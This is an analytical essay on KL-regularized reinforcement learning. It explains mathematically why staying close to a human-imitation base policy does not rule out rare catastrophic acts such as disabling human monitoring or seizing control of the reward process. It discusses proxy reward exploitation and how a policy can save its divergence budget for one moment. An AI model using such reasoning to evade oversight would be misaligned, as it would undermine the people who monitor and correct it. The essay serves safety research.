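# Why a small KL divergence from a model of human behavior does not guarantee safe behavior

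## Human-imitation base policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. Training changes the system's policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), so a language model is already a policy before reinforcement learning begins.

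Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they optimize a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A policy can raise U by raising either V or X. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) recall a simulated humanoid that was meant to walk, but whose reward produced a bizarre form of locomotion instead. They worry more about a far more capable system that gets maximal reward by seizing control of the process that assigns it.

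A popular countermeasure is to keep the system close to human behavior. Developers first train a model, without any reward, to predict what people do or write next. This model is the base policy, β, also called the imitator. They then train a copy of it to score well on U while staying near β, and the copy becomes the optimized policy, π. The people whose behavior β predicts follow the trusted policy, τ. Cohen and colleagues trust these people only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, and the demonstrators may be foolish or unkind in other ways.

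### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of "near" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π||β) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/β(a)], summed over all actions a.

KL(π||β) is the average, weighted by the optimized policy π's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability for each action and the base policy β's. If β takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while π takes each half the time, then KL(π||β) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. This result is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give 0.74 bits, since one bit is about 0.69 nats.

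Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(π||β) in terms of an observer who sees the actions and tries to tell whether π or β produced them. If π produced them, the divergence is the expected amount of evidence the observer gets for π over β.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the example lowers the divergence to 0.37 nats, because the average is then taken over β's actions. Fitting an imitator to demonstrations reduces KL(τ||β), an average under the human demonstrators. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives this for standard supervised training. The penalty on the optimized policy instead controls KL(π||β), an average under π.

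For a model that generates its output step by step, the KL divergence of a whole episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Even a small divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer and 10,000 nats over a million tokens of work by an agent. This total is what matters for safety, and the KL budget is the most a policy may accumulate over an episode or a lifetime. Cohen and colleagues define their budget by the worst case over everything the agent might observe.

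Training code usually applies the KL penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each token receives a penalty proportional to log π − log β and the reward usually comes only at the end of the response. Some objectives, such as the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), also divide the summed penalties by the length of the response. This penalizes the average per token, so the total can grow with length without increasing the penalty.

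An average also doesn't show where the deviation occurs. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes a setting where the reward depends only on whether a model's final answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the reasoning adds KL at every step, while changing the answer adds it at only a handful of tokens, so optimization favors changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) reports the same concentration in a case where the deviation was useful. The researchers trained a small language model to add numbers, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer ones. Success depended on a few "critical tokens" where the model had to depart from its earlier habits. The standard penalty kept pulling the probabilities of those tokens back toward their old values, and relaxing it where the original model was unsure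 let the model learn the correct choices. These departures produced right answers, but a harmful plan could depend on just as few tokens.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

The usual training objective subtracts the divergence from the reward:

maximize E[U] − λ·KL(π||β),

where the expectation runs over what π does and λ is the penalty weight, the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. For a finite set of actions the solution takes a few lines. Require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. This gives ln π(a) = ln β(a) + U(a)/λ + a constant, and exponentiating gives

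π(a) ∝ β(a) · exp(U(a)/λ).

Fan adds that the objective is strictly concave in π, so this is the only maximum.

The optimal policy multiplies each action's probability under the base policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one action's reward is higher than another's by λ, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. In the two-action example, if A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, the optimal policy at λ = 1 takes B 23% of the time, up from 10% under the base policy. At λ = 0.455 it reaches the even split of the earlier example, and at λ = 0.1 it takes B more than 99.9% of the time.

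Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and exp(U/λ) as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this in translation, dialogue and code generation, where models produced repetitive and less fluent text.

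The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real algorithms only approximate it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. The basic policy-gradient method with the KL penalty first drives that response's probability to almost zero while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it.

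Under a hard budget, π maximizes E[U] subject to KL(π||β) ≤ δ, so no reward, however large, can push the divergence above δ. A fixed penalty instead lets π diverge further whenever the added reward exceeds the added penalty, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. For any given reward function, some λ usually reproduces the optimum of a given budget, but that λ has to be found, and it changes when the reward function does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty does keep the divergence to at most 1/λ nats, because π must do at least as well as β on the penalized objective. If rewards are unbounded, this limit no longer holds. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats the penalty as a constraint of the form KL ≤ δ moved into the objective, which is a fair account of its purpose, although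 moving the constraint there removes the guarantee that the divergence stays within δ.

Pursuing high reward favors a small λ. Huang and colleagues note that λ generally has to shrink in proportion to ε for a policy penalized for diverging from a fixed base model to come within ε of the best achievable reward.

### The safety argument

Cohen and colleagues sum up the hope behind the method in the phrase "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". Take some specific harmful act, such as disabling the monitoring that humans rely on. The argument then runs:

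1. The human demonstrators would not do it. (The trusted policy τ avoids the act.)
2. The base policy is close to the demonstrators. (Training on their behavior has made β a good predictor of τ.)
3. The optimized policy is close to the base policy. (A penalty or a budget keeps KL(π||β) small.)

Therefore the optimized policy will not do it.

The KL penalty appeals to developers largely for practical reasons. They don't have to list forbidden acts in advance or repair the reward, because human behavior implicitly supplies the prohibitions, including ones no one would think to write down. They can also compute the log-ratio between the policy and the base model at every token they sample.

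The mathematics also looks reassuring. If the base policy gives an action probability zero, that probability stays at zero, because the optimum multiplies it by a finite factor and any other choice makes the divergence infinite. KL divergence is also very sensitive to base probabilities near zero. The even split between A and B has a divergence of 0.51 nats when the base policy gives B one chance in ten, but 9.7 nats when it gives B one chance in a billion. A distance that only subtracted one probability from the other would be similar in the two cases, because B's probability rises by 0.4 in the first and by 0.5 in the second.

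In practice, however, probabilities are rarely exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that language models usually give every token some positive probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The protection therefore depends on how small the probabilities are, and the argument is only as strong as the bounds that connect its premises. Those bounds are loose because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Even if β is near τ and π is near β, π may not be near τ.

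### How developers use the penalty

The objective is older than large language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jaques and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning". Ziegler and colleagues made it part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2019. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to increase the predicted reward, with a KL penalty. This line of work, which is behind ChatGPT, continued with Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and with Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues in 2022.

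Throughout this period, the penalty was only meant to keep the text fluent and varied, and to keep the policy from producing outputs that the reward model could not score reliably. It succeeded at both, but that is weak evidence that it prevents rare catastrophic acts, which those experiments did not measure.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which the base policy is a frozen copy of either the pretrained model or a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the fine-tuned model the usual choice. Cohen and colleagues oversimplified in 2024 when they described all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners held to a "purely predictive" base policy. A model fine-tuned on human demonstrations still imitates people, but only selected people doing an assigned job.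 Often the demonstrations do not come from humans. DeepSeek, for instance, first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning and used their output to train the general model that then entered the final round of training. A base policy made this way inherits habits from earlier optimization, which weakens the second premise before any further training begins.

The third premise has held up less well, because many recent training recipes have no KL term. The Allen Institute for AI dropped it from *Olmo 3* (2025), described this as common practice, and reported no resulting over-optimization or instability. The Chinese company Z.ai removed it from the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026) to speed up improvement. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs without it, on tasks including software engineering and tool use. These recipes typically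 keep clipping, which limits how much any one update can gain by moving away from the recent policy but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the base model over a whole run.

The argument for removing the KL penalty depends on the source of the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) observes that RLHF needs the penalty because its reward model learned from data collected under the reference policy. A program that checks mathematical answers works equally well on unfamiliar outputs, and omitting the penalty saves the memory that the reference model would occupy. This argument is reasonable for mathematics but less so for an agent with wide access to a computer, where passing the tests is itself a proxy for doing the task as intended.

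Some developers still use the penalty. DeepSeek kept it in V3.2 but varied its strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none often worked better for mathematics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends adding it when RLHF training collapses early. Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on coding problems. Without any constraint, its reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as the KL divergence spiked. With the ordinary penalty, training stayed stable but the model stopped improving. These results are in tension with the Olmo 3 report, though differences in model size and algorithm may explain why. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds the literature split. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes, so it does not settle what the leading closed laboratories do.

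Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the policy. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's earlier work and a method called ProRL as examples. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after t rounds is proportional to β·exp(t·U/λ), so ten rounds at a given λ produce the same policy as one round at λ/10. The policy can therefore stay close to its reference in every round while moving steadily away from the original model of human behavior.

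## How likely a rare action can become under a KL limit

Suppose the optimized policy π must satisfy KL(π||β) ≤ b over a whole episode, where β is the base policy and b is the KL budget. Let E be an event the designers want to prevent, such as the system disabling its monitoring at any point in the episode. Together, b and β(E) determine how large π(E) can get.

### The bound for a single event

Sort all possible outcomes into two groups, those where E happens and those where it doesn't. Merging outcomes this way cannot increase the KL divergence. An observer who learns only whether E happened has, on average, no more evidence about which policy was acting than one who watches every action. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, call this the data-processing inequality and use it to bound the probability of single events. With p for π(E) and q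 for β(E), it gives

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ b.

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. It grows as p rises above q, so the largest permitted p is the one that makes the two sides equal. That equation has no tidy solution, but Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a simple upper limit. Expand the logarithms. The terms p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) never fall below −ln 2, their value at p = 1/2, and the term −(1 − p)·ln(1 − q) is never negative. This leaves p·ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ b, or

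π(E) ≤ (b + ln 2) / ln(1/β(E)).

The limit on π(E) depends on the rarity of E only through a logarithm. If the probability of E under the base policy falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the limit only halves.

A policy that controls its whole output, as a language model does, can reach the two-coin limit. It multiplies the probability of every outcome in E by p/q and of every other outcome by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The ratio is then constant within each group, so merging the outcomes into two groups doesn't lower the KL divergence. The resulting policy does E with probability p, in the ways the base policy would have done it, and otherwise behaves as the base policy does when E doesn't happen. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the matching result for a single rare action of probability δ. Under a fixed KL budget, the action's largest possible probability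 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ). The weak dependence on rarity therefore comes from KL divergence itself, not from a loose proof.

### One chance in a billion

Let β(E) be one in a billion, so that ln(1/β(E)) = 9 × 2.303 = 20.72. With a budget of 10 nats, the simple limit on p is (10 + 0.69)/20.72 = 0.52. This limit is almost exact here, because the step that introduced ln 2 loses very little when p is near one half, so 10 nats is enough to make the event happen slightly more than half the time.

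With a budget of 0.1 nats, the simple limit is (0.1 + 0.69)/20.72 = 3.8%, which is too high because the ln 2 term is now much larger than the budget. The two-coin formula gives the exact answer. At p = 0.0068, its first term is 0.0068 × ln(6,800,000) = 0.0068 × 15.73 = 0.107 and its second is 0.9932 × (−0.0068) = −0.007, which sum to 0.1. The optimized policy can therefore do E in about 0.7% of episodes, or one in 150, which is nearly seven million times as often as the base policy. This fits within the budget because KL is an average over episodes, and the large log-ratio of 15.7 nats applies only in the few where E happens.

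Solving the two-coin formula for other cases gives the largest π(E) that each budget permits:

| β(E) | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

Making E certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/β(E)), which is 20.7 nats (about 30 bits) when β(E) is one in a billion. Each further tenfold decrease in β(E) raises this minimum by only 2.3 nats.

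Pinsker's inequality, a more familiar guarantee, limits the change in any event's probability to √(b/2). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies it to the rate at which a model gives unsafe answers. The inequality is useful for common behavior but weaker than the bound above for rare events. It allows a rise of 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats and sets no limit at 10 nats. The same paper points out that both guarantees cover only the prompts on which the KL was computed. Its training penalty applied to prompts with a guardrail, so the small divergences logged in training do not limit unsafe answers in chats without one.

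A fixed penalty can protect better than these figures suggest. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum π ∝ β·exp(U/λ) cannot raise any outcome's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/λ). *SAGE* (2026) proves a related result for tasks where the base policy rarely earns any reward, and treats it as a drawback because training then does little to make rare successes more likely. The same limit helps safety by keeping rare harmful actions rare. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion event E stays below about 0.002%. The penalty also keeps the divergence within 1/λ = 10 nats, but that bound alone would allow E a probability of up to 52%.

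This protection fails abruptly as λ shrinks. If E earns reward 1 and everything else earns 0, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability of E to 33%, and lowering it to 0.04 raises the probability to 99%. Rewards that add up over a long task have the same effect because they increase R.

### Saving a budget and spending it at once

An episode's divergence is a sum over its steps, so a step uses up budget only if π differs from β there. A policy can copy the base policy exactly for a million tokens and still have the entire budget left for one moment, such as the first time a new kind of situation arises.

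KL divergence can look negligible per token even when the total is large enough to make a rare event certain. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes 20.7 nats, which is only 0.00002 nats per token over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL divergence.

A policy can reach a rare outcome through steps that each look ordinary. If the base policy gives each of thirty successive choices a probability of one half, the full sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. A policy that always makes the required choice adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence per step, or about 21 nats in total, without ever taking a step that is unlikely under the base policy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly works through choices that were already plausible under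 the base model. Even at the positions where the trained and base models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions in a model trained without a KL penalty, and at over 98% in one trained under tighter constraints.

A model's first few tokens can determine most of what follows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, again without a KL penalty. The divergence peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterward. In one model, training raised the probability of an opening that begins with "Alright" from 4% to 58%, which by the two-coin formula requires at least 1.2 nats. For another model, the base version solved 78% of a set of mathematics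 problems when it continued from the trained version's opening, compared with 42% on its own and 75% for the trained version. When the trained version continued from the base version's opening, it solved only 44%.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller model on harder competition problems. Forcing its first word recovered only about a third of the gain from training. Using the trained model's choice at 4% of positions recovered 90% of the gain and nearly doubled the length of the responses, although the base model still wrote the other 96%. These experiments measured useful changes in mathematics, so they don't show how often training produces harmful ones.

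Divergence can grow even faster when developers keep moving the anchor during training. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on adapting robot-control models, gives an example with bell curves of fixed width. If every round shifts the center by the same amount in the same direction, the divergence from the starting point after K rounds is K² times the divergence after one round. A hundred rounds of 0.01 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 100 nats from the starting point, although the per-round divergences sum to only 1 nat.

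### The two directions of KL

All of these limits are for a given β(E), but the safety argument requires π to be close to the human demonstrators, meaning that KL(π||τ) is small. The penalty controls KL(π||β) and training the imitator reduces KL(τ||β), but the two together do not limit KL(π||τ).

KL(τ||β) averages over what the humans do. It is large if β gives too little probability to something they do often, but it hardly changes if β gives a little probability to things they never do. Suppose β copies the humans perfectly except that it gives a total probability ε to actions they would never take. Then KL(τ||β) = −ln(1 − ε), which is approximately ε when ε is small. Removing a one-in-a-billion error would reduce the divergence by only a billionth of a nat, so training does almost nothing to correct such an error.

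Cohen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that for any ε > 0, KL(π||β) and KL(τ||β) can both be at most ε while KL(π||τ) is infinite. Their proof uses a single yes-or-no action. The humans (τ) never take it, while π and β both take it with probability ε/2 (or 1/2 if ε is above 1). For ε = 0.02, that probability is 1%. Then KL(π||β) is 0 because the two policies are identical, and KL(τ||β) = −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01. But KL(π||τ) includes the term 0.01·ln(0.01/0), which is infinite.

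In this example, the divergence is infinite even though the forbidden act happens only 1% of the time. The proposition shows that a policy close to the imitator need not be close to the humans, and the two-coin formula shows how likely a forbidden act E can become. If the humans never do E and KL(τ||β) is 0.01 nats, β(E) can be as high as 1%. At that value, a budget of 0.1 nats lets π do E 8% of the time, and a budget of 4.6 nats lets π do it always. The imitator's errors also add up over time, and once they total a few nats, its accuracy alone places no useful limit on β(E).

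Training code can also penalize the wrong direction of the KL. Training software estimates the KL from sampled text, then adjusts the model to reduce the estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a popular way of doing this reduces the reverse quantity, KL(β||π), instead. The error appears in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. With another estimate, the adjustments average out to zero, so the penalty has no effect. Multiplying the log-ratio, held fixed, by the gradient of the sampled output's log-probability corrects both errors. Applying that correction separately at each token still leaves out how one token changes the divergence of later ones.

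The reversal matters a great deal for rare events, because KL(β||π) mainly penalizes π for giving low probability to what β usually does. Moving probability p onto E gives a divergence of about −ln(1 − p), however rare E is under β. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to a 50% chance gives 0.69 nats in this direction, compared with 9.7 in the intended one. If E earns reward 1, everything else earns 0 and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy does E about 0.002% of the time under the intended penalty and 90% of the time under the reversed one. Actual training might never reach the reversed optimum, since it would first have to sample E by chance.

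### What an exact zero guarantees

The safety argument would hold for E if the anchor were the true human policy τ and τ gave E a probability of exactly zero. Any finite KL(π||τ) would then rule E out, whatever the budget, the episode length or the reward for E. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes the same fact as a limitation, since no amount of KL-penalized training can teach a model to solve a problem that the reference model has no chance of solving.

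A KL limit guarantees that E never happens only if the anchor gives E a probability of exactly zero. If the anchor gives E a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a limit of 10 nats allows a policy to raise that probability to 4.4%. Developers can create exact zeros by discarding unlikely tokens when they sample from the base model, but this removes only steps that are individually improbable. It would not remove a harmful sequence of thirty steps that each have a probability of 1/2. The guarantee also applies only when KL is measured from τ, and developers have only β, which they learned from a finite record of what people did.

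## Why a Bayesian imitator gives weight to actions no human has taken

An imitator trained on a finite record of human behavior has to predict what people will do next, sometimes in situations unlike any in the record. The ideal method is Bayesian prediction, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the record and weighs each by its plausibility. But even an ideal Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions that no human has taken or ever would take.

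### Averaging over hypotheses

Let each hypothesis ν be a complete policy that people might be following. The predictor starts with a prior weight w(ν) on each hypothesis, and the weights sum to one. As it observes people, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what they did, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. The results are the posterior weights w(ν|h), where h is the history so far. The forecast for the next action is the weighted average

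β(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h) · ν(a|h), summed over all hypotheses ν.

This average is the Bayes mixture. Suppose we have two hypotheses about an employee who can switch off a monitoring system. Under one she never does it, and under the other she does it on 1% of days. With equal prior weights, the forecast probability of a shutdown on the first day is 0.5%. After 100 days without a shutdown, the second hypothesis has a weight of 27% and the forecast is 0.27%. After 1,000 such days, the forecast is about four in ten million. If she would never do it, every forecast is too high, and no finite number of days brings the forecast to zero.

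### The cost of forecasting zero

Developers usually train imitators to minimize logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability the imitator assigned to what happened. If the imitator assigns an event a one-in-a-million chance and the event occurs, the loss is 13.8 nats. If it assigned the event no chance, the loss is infinite. Assigning the one-in-a-million chance adds almost nothing to the loss when the event doesn't occur.

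If an event has probability p, a forecast of q has an expected log loss of −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. Zero is therefore the best forecast only if p = 0, which requires every hypothesis with any weight to rule the event out. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that if training can give zero probability to events missing from the data, the expected KL divergence from the ideal predictor to the learned one can be infinite, however large the sample.

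If an action has been absent on all n past occasions, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. The rule assumes that the action has the same unknown chance θ on every occasion, and that all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. The probability of n absences in a row is then the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 absences is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of one more absence, so the chance that the action occurs is 1/(n + 2).

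After 10,000 observations without the action, the forecast probability of the action is 1/10,002. Making the action certain once then adds ln(10,002) ≈ 9.2 nats of KL divergence, which is within a limit of 10. Hutter (2007) recounts Laplace's own example in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Laplace believed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation, so he put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1/1,826,215. Making even that event certain would add only 14.4 nats.

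Laplace's prior spreads its weight evenly over a continuum of values of θ, so the hypothesis that the action never happens (θ = 0) gets zero weight, which no amount of evidence can raise. Hutter fixes this by putting half the prior weight on θ = 0. The forecast probability of the action after n absences then falls to 1/(n + 2)², or about one in 100 million after 10,000 absences, and the KL divergence needed to make the action certain doubles to 18.4 nats. The prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane forecasts exactly zero after an unbroken run of absences, but Hutter rejects it as unacceptably overconfident.

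### Estimating the weight of everything unseen

Laplace's rule works poorly when there are many possible actions. After n observations with A possible actions, it gives each unseen action a probability of 1/(n + A). If 10,000 observations include only 1,000 distinct tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the rule assigns 82% of the probability to the other 49,000, which is far too much for ordinary text.

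The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of kinds not yet observed is the fraction of observations that are the only one of their kind. If we remove one observation at random, the chance that the rest contain no other like it is exactly this fraction. The next observation is in almost the same position as the one removed, so its chance of being new is about the same. If 300 of 10,000 recorded decisions are the only one of their kind, about 3% of future decisions should be of a kind not yet in the record.

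Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the Good–Turing estimate to false statements by language models. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict from the training text. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up a matching share of real text. Such a model must give statements absent from its training text a total probability close to the Good–Turing estimate. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Even if the training text contains no errors, the rate of false statements is therefore at least the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually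 small.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to question-answering models that can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model with no further training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once.

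Much the same reasoning applies to actions. People will do new things, so a calibrated imitator must give new actions some probability, and it can't fully distinguish the ones people would take from the ones they wouldn't. But the analogy is weaker for behavior that follows a rule. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. People's reluctance to disable safety monitoring is more like a rule than an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, and a good imitator should learn much of it. The Good–Turing estimate therefore gives the total weight on new actions but little information about the probability of any particular catastrophe.

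### A guarantee in the wrong direction

The Bayes mixture is popular in theory because of a strong guarantee with a short proof. The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(τ)·τ(h), where w(τ) is the prior weight of the true human policy. For every history h,

β(h) ≥ w(τ) · τ(h).

The ratio τ(h)/β(h) therefore never exceeds 1/w(τ). Taking logarithms and averaging over what people do gives

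total KL(τ||β) ≤ ln(1/w(τ)).

If the true policy starts with a weight of one in a million, the divergences over every prediction the imitator will ever make add up to at most 13.8 nats, so the average per step shrinks toward zero. The proof requires realizability, meaning that the true policy is among the hypotheses. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a version of the bound for a predictor that has already seen some data. The expected remaining divergence is at most ln(1/w(τ|h)), where w(τ|h) is the posterior weight of the true policy τ given the history h. When that weight is 99%, the bound is 0.01 nats.

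A Bayesian imitator is guaranteed to give every action people take at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. This lower bound is excellent for prediction, but a safe anchor also needs an upper bound on the probability of actions people never take, which the guarantee doesn't provide. Even with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, the imitator can give such an action a probability of 1%, for example if it puts 1% of its weight on a hypothesis that people are certain to disable the monitoring tomorrow.

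The same inequality, β(h) ≥ w(ν)·ν(h), holds for every hypothesis ν in the mixture, including the false ones. This lower bound lets the imitator learn from any kind of demonstrator, but it also makes the imitator give weight to behavior that the true demonstrators would never show. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit this weight.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes the usual training recipe when the demonstrators are experts. It proves that KL(expert||imitator), which runs in the same direction as the KL divergence in the Bayesian guarantee, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The proof requires every candidate policy to give every action at least some minimum probability, because otherwise a single demonstration could produce an infinite loss.

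When there are finitely many situations and actions, the paper's imitator reduces to Laplace's rule, which gives an action the probability (times taken + 1)/(visits + A), where visits is the number of times the experts faced that situation and A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and 10,000 visits, an action the experts never took gets 1/10,002. In a situation the experts never reached, all actions are equally likely. If there are ten, a harmful one gets 10%, and a policy that always takes it there has a KL divergence from the imitator of only 2.3 nats in that situation. The bound allows this because it averages over situations the experts visit. Giving untried actions some probability suits the paper's goal of reaching high reward with fewer trials, where ruling out a good action would be the worse mistake, but it offers little protection when the reward is flawed.

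### Solomonoff induction and simple behavior

Realizability is easier to satisfy with more hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving simpler ones more weight. The description length K(x) of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. A string of a million ones has a short description, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. Solomonoff induction is the Bayes mixture that gives each hypothesis ν a prior weight of 2^−K(ν), so each extra bit of description length halves the weight.

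The guarantee then becomes K(τ)·ln 2 nats. For a human policy that takes a billion bits to describe, the bound is 693 million nats. However, Hutter shows that far fewer errors may remain once past observations contain most of the information about the policy. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the choice of programming language changes every description length by up to a constant, which matters when data are scarce. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning because they think a problem that arises even there deserves attention in real systems.

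Such a predictor has particular trouble ruling out simple behavior in new situations. Any program that has predicted people well can be modified to predict action B once event E happens. If E and B together take 20 bits to describe, the modified program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't change that ratio. When E happens, the modified program still has about a millionth of the original's weight, and it predicts B with certainty.

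The weight depends heavily on how simple B and E are. For B, an instruction such as "approve every request" takes few bits to specify in a system that already handles requests. Specifying one particular thousand-word text to recite takes thousands of bits, so that exception has negligible weight. Among the things people would never do, the simplest therefore keep the most weight.

Hutter gives a pure example of this effect. After Solomonoff's predictor has seen n ones in a row, it gives a zero next a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For most n, this is at most about 1/n. It is much higher when n has a short description, such as 2²⁰, because "ones until step 2²⁰" is a short program. Hutter compares this to the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000.

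These spikes cannot be large very often. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that when a sequence follows a fixed program, the probabilities of all the wrong predictions sum over all time to at most K·ln 2. This bound is reassuring for prediction, where errors count on average, but a policy that has not yet used its KL budget needs only one large spike to take an action no human has taken.

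### Humility and miscalibration

The weight on unseen actions can be exactly right given the evidence. If many kinds of action have each been absent 10,000 times and Laplace's assumptions hold, about one in 10,002 of them will occur at the next opportunity. A predictor that gave them all a lower probability would do worse overall. That probability is too high for actions people would never take, but those actions can't be identified from the record alone. Better training on the same data therefore can't remove the weight without making other predictions worse.

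A model is miscalibrated when it gives something a weight that the evidence doesn't justify. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of a poor model with an old type of language model that sees only the previous two words. If a sentence says that a woman was "completely out of", the model sees only "out of", which could be followed by "her mind" or "his mind". Across the female and male versions of the sentence, it is wrong at least half the time, although the beginning of each sentence settles the answer. A better model removes this kind of error.

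Kalai and colleagues also explain why standard training tends to produce calibration. If a model assigned too much total probability to its high-probability statements, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, and training can usually find such a simple improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

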